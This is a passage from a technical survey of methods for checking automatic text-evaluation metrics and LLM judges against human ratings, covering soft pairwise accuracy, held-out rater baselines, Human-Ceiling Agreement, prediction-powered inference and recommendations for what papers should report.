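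Pairwise accuracy with credit for ties handles ties better, provided that researchers first apply tie calibration to metrics that never tie. On the English-to-German data from 2022, Deutsch and colleagues found that the experts tied 53% of pairs, MaTESe 72% and MetricX only 0.7%. Because a single accuracy figure can hide whether a metric is better at identifying ties or at picking the better output, they also define precision and recall separately for each task. For ties, precision is the share of the metric's tied pairs that people also tied, and recall is the share of people's tied pairs that the metric also tied. On a mostly good set, these figures show whether a metric's accuracy comes from ordering outputs or just from calling most of them equal.

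Whole systems rarely tie exactly, but good ones can be so close that people can't reliably tell them apart. Plain pairwise accuracy then marks a metric right or wrong on what is nearly a coin toss. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, proposed soft pairwise accuracy, which the 2024 WMT contest adopted. As described earlier, it compares a p-value from the human ratings with one from the metric's scores. To get each p-value, the researchers calculate the gap between the two systems' average scores. For each input, they then swap the two systems' scores at random or leave them, recalculate the gap, and repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of repeats in which the gap is at least as large as the real one. It is near 0 if the first system is clearly better, near 1 if it is clearly worse and near 0.5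 if there is nothing between them. For $N$ systems, the full formula is

$$\text{SPA} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\left|p^{\text{human}}_{ij}-p^{\text{metric}}_{ij}\right|\right)$$

Suppose the human p-value is 0.45, so people barely prefer the first system, and a metric's p-value is 0.55, so it barely favors the second. The metric gets 0 under plain pairwise accuracy but 0.90 under the soft version.

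Soft pairwise accuracy also separates metrics better than plain pairwise accuracy. With 14 systems, plain accuracy can take only 92 values, and the 21 metrics on the 2022 English-to-German data received only 11 different scores, with five metrics tied on one score. Soft pairwise accuracy gave all 21 metrics different scores and showed 163 significant differences between them, compared with 108 for the plain version. Across six datasets, it showed 31% more significant differences on average. It also changed less when Thompson and colleagues left out some of the systems.

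Its values are hard to interpret on their own, though. If all the systems are equally good, the human p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A metric that never separates any two systems, with a p-value of 0.5 every time, averages 0.75, while one that orders them at random, with its own evenly spread p-values, averages 0.67. So a useless metric can still score fairly high when the systems are close, and scores from different contests aren't comparable. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, object more generally that p-values measure neither the size of a difference nor the probability that it is real, and call the measure a heuristic.

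### Comparing the metric with a person

Neither a person nor a perfect metric would reach a correlation of 1.0 with human ratings, because the ratings are noisy. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) therefore recommends reporting an upper bound. Researchers get a second reference point by holding out each rater in turn and correlating that person's ratings with the average of the others' ratings.

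Narayanan did this for SummEval's three experts. The last row shows the highest correlation a perfect metric could reach, given the noise in the experts' average ratings.

| Correlation with expert ratings | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 judge | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| One expert against the other two | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Ceiling for a perfect metric | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

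The judge's correlations for consistency and relevance are almost the same, but it does as well as an expert on relevance and far worse than one on consistency. The experts' figures are probably somewhat high, because the experts saw one another's first-round scores before giving their final ones. The baseline also depends on who the raters are, since SummEval's crowd workers agreed with one another but not with the experts or the judge.

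Using agreement between people as the baseline also changes how good a metric looks when the ratings are labels. Han and colleagues compared 54 LLM judges with people marking answers to questions. The best judge's average kappa with a person was 0.813, well below the maximum of 1.0 but slightly higher than the 0.801 between two people.

Baselines can mislead when raters disagree a lot. Elangovan and colleagues grouped SummEval's relevance ratings by how closely the three experts agreed. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha among the experts, and between their median rating and that of Mistral Large, the LLM judge.

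| Summaries | Among experts | Judge and experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| All three experts gave the same rating (14%) | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| All three gave different ratings (19%) | −0.09 | 0.32 |

Over all the summaries, the judge seems to agree with the experts as well as they agree with one another. Elangovan and colleagues argue that noisy ratings create this impression, because on the summaries where the experts agree, the judge matches them much less often than they match one another. In a simulation, even random labels could appear to agree with the majority label better than people agreed with each other, if enough of the human labels conflicted. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by how certain the raters were.

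But the human figures in the last two rows follow from how the researchers sorted the summaries. Selecting summaries on which the experts agreed guarantees an alpha of 1.00, and selecting those on which they all differed guarantees a very low one. The judge's 0.43 is more informative because it shows that the judge often gave a different rating even when all three experts agreed.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses published tests of LLM judges that rated code summaries, messages explaining code changes, and the readability of code. Such tests usually compare the judge's agreement with the median human rating against the agreement between single raters. This favours the judge, because a median contains less noise than one person's rating. To make the comparison fair, the reanalysis compares each rater with the median of the others.

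| Krippendorff's alpha | Judge with the median | Between single raters | Held-out rater with the others' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages, why the change was made: all | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| The same, most disputed half | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Readability: all | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Summaries of Java code, adequacy: most disputed 4% | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

In the first and third rows, the judge beats the single raters but not the held-out rater. In the second, most of its lead disappears and the rest is not statistically significant. In the last row the lead remains, so the researchers added a control. They held out one person as the judge and called a summary disputed if the other two raters disagreed. This human judge led the remaining raters by 0.48, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 on the same summaries, so the lead came from selecting disputed summaries.

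Across all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the held-out rater in all nine task-criterion comparisons, though on readability the gap could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not do consistently better. The method requires the individual ratings, and a held-out rater is a useful baseline only when each output has at least four raters. The control that uses one group of raters to sort the outputs and another to test the judge needs six raters per output.

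He and colleagues also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement. For output $i$, let $D_i$ be the average distance between the judge's rating and each human rating, $C_i$ the average distance between two human ratings, and $R_i$ the average distance from the human ratings of a random scorer that uses each rating as often as people do overall. The weight $w_i$ is $R_i - C_i$, or 0 if that is negative, and

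$$\text{HCA} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(R_i-D_i)}{\sum_i w_i\,(R_i-C_i)}$$

A random scorer gets an HCA of 0 and people get 1. The weights remove outputs on which people disagree more than chance would predict, and they also counteract skew. Suppose all the raters give 90 outputs a 5 and the other ten a 4. A judge that gives everything a 5 matches them on 90% of the outputs but gets an HCA of 0, because the ten outputs rated 4 make up 90% of the denominator. Because the score depends mostly on those ten outputs, its confidence interval should be wide.

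### Combining the metric with human ratings

A metric that is too unreliable to replace people can still reduce the number of human ratings needed. Deriu and colleagues first tested metrics as a replacement, using them to decide whether one system in each pair was significantly better. About half of these verdicts agreed with those from human ratings. The most common error was finding a difference where the human ratings showed none.

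Their own method works on preferences, where each comparison of two outputs ends in a win, a draw or a loss:

1. The metric compares the two systems' outputs on every input.
2. People compare a small batch of the same outputs.
3. The overlap shows how often the metric reports a win, draw or loss when people report each of these. The model treats these error rates as uncertain, because they come from a small sample.
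4. A Bayesian model combines the human verdicts with the corrected metric verdicts to estimate the true win and loss rates.
5. If the probability that one system wins more often than it loses exceeds 97.5%, people stop rating that pair. Otherwise they rate another batch, until the budget runs out.

| | Chatbots | Summaries, relevance | English-to-German translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric alone reaches the human verdict (average) | 47% | 55% | 52% |
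| Human ratings needed, no metric | 59% | 43% | 34% |
| Human ratings needed, most helpful metric | 49% | 39% | 33% |

Deriu and colleagues report that their method needs only about half the usual ratings, but most of that saving comes from stopping early. Averaged over the tests, the method needed 43% of the usual ratings with people alone, 40% with people and a metric, and 38% with people and a simulated ideal metric. They attribute the small gain from adding a metric to the quality of the metrics, which date from 2021 or earlier, though the result for the ideal metric suggests that a better one would have saved few additional ratings. They also point out a weakness that matters for good systems. If one system wins 2% of comparisons, loses 1% and draws 97%, enough ratings will show a statistically significant difference that hardly anyone would notice.

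Gao, Sicilia and Shi used prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that corrects the human average instead of modelling each verdict. Suppose a metric scores two systems on 1,000 inputs, and people rate both systems' outputs on 100 of them. Let $\bar h$ be the average human gap between the systems on the 100 rated inputs, $\bar m_L$ the metric's average gap on the same inputs, and $\bar m_U$ its average gap on the other 900. The estimate of the true gap is

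$$\bar h + \lambda\,(\bar m_U-\bar m_L)$$

where $\lambda$ converts metric points into human points. Say the human gap is 0.30, the metric's gap is 0.10 on the rated inputs and 0.06 on the rest, and $\lambda$ is 2. The rated inputs happened to favour the first system more than usual, so the estimate falls to $0.30 - 2 \times 0.04 = 0.22$. If the metric always favours the first system by some fixed amount, that amount appears in both metric averages and cancels. With a fixed $\lambda$, the estimate is right on average even for a badly biased metric.

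When there are many more unrated inputs than rated ones, the share of human ratings saved is about $r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between the human gap and the metric's gap on single inputs. A correlation of 0.6 saves 36%, and one of 0.35 saves 12%. If a narrow range of quality lowers the correlation from 0.6 to 0.35, the metric saves fewer human ratings on those outputs, and the correlation needs no correction. The fall from 43% to 40% reported by Deriu and colleagues is a saving of about 7%, which matches a correlation of 0.26 under this formula.

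On six WMT datasets, the combined method gave narrower confidence intervals than human ratings alone, whether it used BLEU or MetricX, though MetricX helped much more. The intervals still contained the true gap about 95% of the time. Intervals from GEMBA's scores alone were very narrow and contained it only about 30% of the time.

The Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio, a new way to rank metrics, averages $r^2$ over all pairs of systems. On the 2022 English-to-German data, it gave significant differences for 412 of 465 pairs of metrics, compared with 306 for soft pairwise accuracy. Because squaring removes the sign, a metric that ranks outputs backwards can score well, so the ratio doesn't measure agreement.

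The method has some practical limitations. In simulations with few human ratings, the standard significance test found too many false differences, and a test based on random swaps was safer. People should also rate both systems on the same inputs, because using different inputs for each system increased the variance of estimates from human ratings alone by 16% to 181%. So far, Gao, Sicilia and Shi have tested the method only on translation.

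### What to report

Readers can correct for most of the problems above if a paper that compares a metric with human ratings states the following:

- **Rating distribution.** Give the number of outputs at each rating, for each system, and explain how the researchers chose the outputs and any weights.
- **Scale.** Give the number of points, what they mean, and whether the final ratings are averages, medians or merged categories.
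- **Level of correlation.** Name the coefficient, say whether it covers pooled outputs, whole systems or outputs for the same input, and give the number of systems and any inputs left out because of ties.
- **Rater reliability.** Say who the raters were and how many rated each output, and give a held-out rater's result on the same statistic as the metric's. He and colleagues also ask researchers to publish every individual rating.
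- **Confidence interval.** With 170 outputs, a correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.44, which is wider than the gap between many competing metrics.
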